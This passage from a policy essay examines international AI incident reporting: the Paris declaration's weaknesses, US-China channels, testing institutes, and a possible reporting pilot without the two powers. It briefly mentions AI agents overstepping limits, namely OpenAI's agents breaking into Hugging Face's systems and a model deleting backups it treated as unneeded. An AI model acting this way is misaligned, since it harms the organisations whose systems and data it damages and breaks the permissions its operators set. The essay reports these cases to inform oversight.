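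The United States and China did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the talks. Macron described broader agreement than the signatures support, writing on X that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after a serious incident. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) also reports agreement among the participants.

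### Does the declaration lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak. Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models but did not agree on when to use them. They would support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The commitment to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise sounds much stronger, but it would have no effect in a country without such standards.

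The criticism also applies to incident reporting. The Paris declaration sets no reporting threshold, deadline or penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted firmer terms under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets deadlines and names who receives the reports, so the declaration adds little for them in Europe. It could add more in Canada or Japan if the two companies took its promise to share information to cover governments there too.

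A defender could reply that rival companies and very different governments would never have signed a text with penalties, and that people can exchange warnings without them. The nuclear reporting system supports this reply up to a point, since its members include bitter rivals and choose which events to share.

That system also has a named coordinator in each country, but the Paris Declaration has none. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault on 10 November would have found no one to call in the declaration. The signatories could correct this without adding any means of enforcement, by publishing a list of contacts and agreeing on what a first alert should contain. For near misses, such a list would probably be more useful than a fine that authorities could rarely impose.

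### Other channels

**The United States and China.** In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help in an emergency. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese company's systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government would want to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

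An emergency line between Washington and Beijing does little for other countries. A records office in Singapore or Finland would learn about a fault only if one of the two governments chose to pass the warning on. An emergency line also doesn't need reports of the ordinary near misses that Wong wanted to collect. But it does suggest that the two rivals, which stayed out of both the September Call and the Paris Declaration, may still see a use for telling each other about AI failures. That fits with Lee's report that on 24 September Tan Kiat How named incident reporting as possible common ground between countries.

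Government bodies that test AI models cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Singapore and the United States were founding members in 2024. The Paris signatories recognised the network's role in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible across regions, but gave it no role in incident reporting.

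The network could still investigate reported failures, which a reporting scheme would need. If three agencies reported that an agent had deleted their backups, an institute could build a copy of a records office, run several versions of the model in it and see which ones made the mistake. The agencies might lack the staff to do this, and the developer might be slow to answer.

On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They will explore having Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, share best practice on security and testing and exchange knowledge of the risks of advanced AI. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies would also be involved. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention incident reports or the pilot. The countries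 could share lessons from incidents when they exchange knowledge of risks, but neither has promised to do so.

The UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications ministry summed up the main message as a call for human-centred, well-governed AI whose benefits are shared more evenly. The Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the September Call. That is encouraging for the Call's general aims, but such a broad message does not commit anyone to exchanging incident reports.

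The October meeting in Singapore that Ng covered may have been more useful for this purpose. Governments at the meeting asked OpenAI and Anthropic to report AI cyberattacks faster. Less than a month later, both companies signed a declaration in favour of timely sharing of information about serious cyber incidents with governments. There is no evidence that the request led them to sign. Singapore has not signed the declaration, but it could still cite it the next time it asks the companies to report faster.

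### What could a pilot learn without the United States and China?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither government has publicly signalled that it will join Wong's pilot. Their absence would matter less for users' reports than for almost any other kind of cooperation on AI safety, because organisations all over the world run the same models. For example, agencies in Kenya, Finland and Singapore could discover without American reports that a model treated backups as unneeded files. A records office in Ohio that gave the model the same permissions would be at risk too.

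They would, however, find rare faults more slowly. Suppose the participating countries have 20,000 organisations using the model, a fault affects one in 5,000 of them each year, and organisations report one case in five. There would be an average of four cases a year but only 0.8 reports. If the cases were independent, the chance of receiving at least two reports in a year, enough to suggest a pattern, would be about 19%. If the United States joined and raised the number of organisations to 100,000, that chance would be about 91%.

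For a common fault, the extra organisations would make little difference. If one organisation in 200 encountered it each year, the original 20,000 would have about 100 cases and submit about 20 reports. All these numbers are invented, but they suggest that the organisers of a pilot without the two largest AI powers should look first for common failures, and should conclude little from a year without reports of a rare one.

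Large international companies could narrow the gap by giving participants useful reports of failures that happened outside their countries. A bank that ran the same AI agent in New York and Singapore might notice a failure in New York and describe it to the Singaporean authorities, if its contracts and American law allowed this.

The pilot would have more trouble with failures that users never see, such as those in developers' own tests. If it collected only users' reports, it would miss these failures even if every country joined. To learn about them, the pilot would need to include developers, or governments that can compel developers to disclose them.

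The Paris signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not the US government, so American companies can evidently endorse sharing information with foreign governments without waiting for their own. It is unclear whether they would continue to do so if the US government objected. The pilot could invite these companies to investigate reports about their models even if the United States did not join.

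No Chinese developer is on either Paris list, so the participants would have less to build on with Chinese developers. But some of these developers publish the weights of their models, which lets anyone with enough computing power run them. An institute in a participating country could keep the exact version that failed and repeat the task without the developer's help. It might establish that the model deletes backups under certain instructions, but it could not see the training data that led the model to do so. If a model were available only as an online service, the institute would depend on the supplier to keep the old version running.

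The incidents reported to the pilot would also depend on which countries join. If few of their organisations used Chinese models, a lack of reports about those models would not show whether they are safe. The participants could reduce this problem by recording roughly which models their organisations use, and by including countries where Chinese models are common.

Waiting for both powers would probably take a long time. The nuclear exchange began among OECD countries, which shows that a smaller group can start and admit others later. But the comparison is too favorable to Wong's pilot, because the United States, which had more power reactors than any other country, already belonged to the OECD when the nuclear trial began. An AI pilot without the United States would start with many of the technology's users but none of the governments with the most direct authority over its leading developers.
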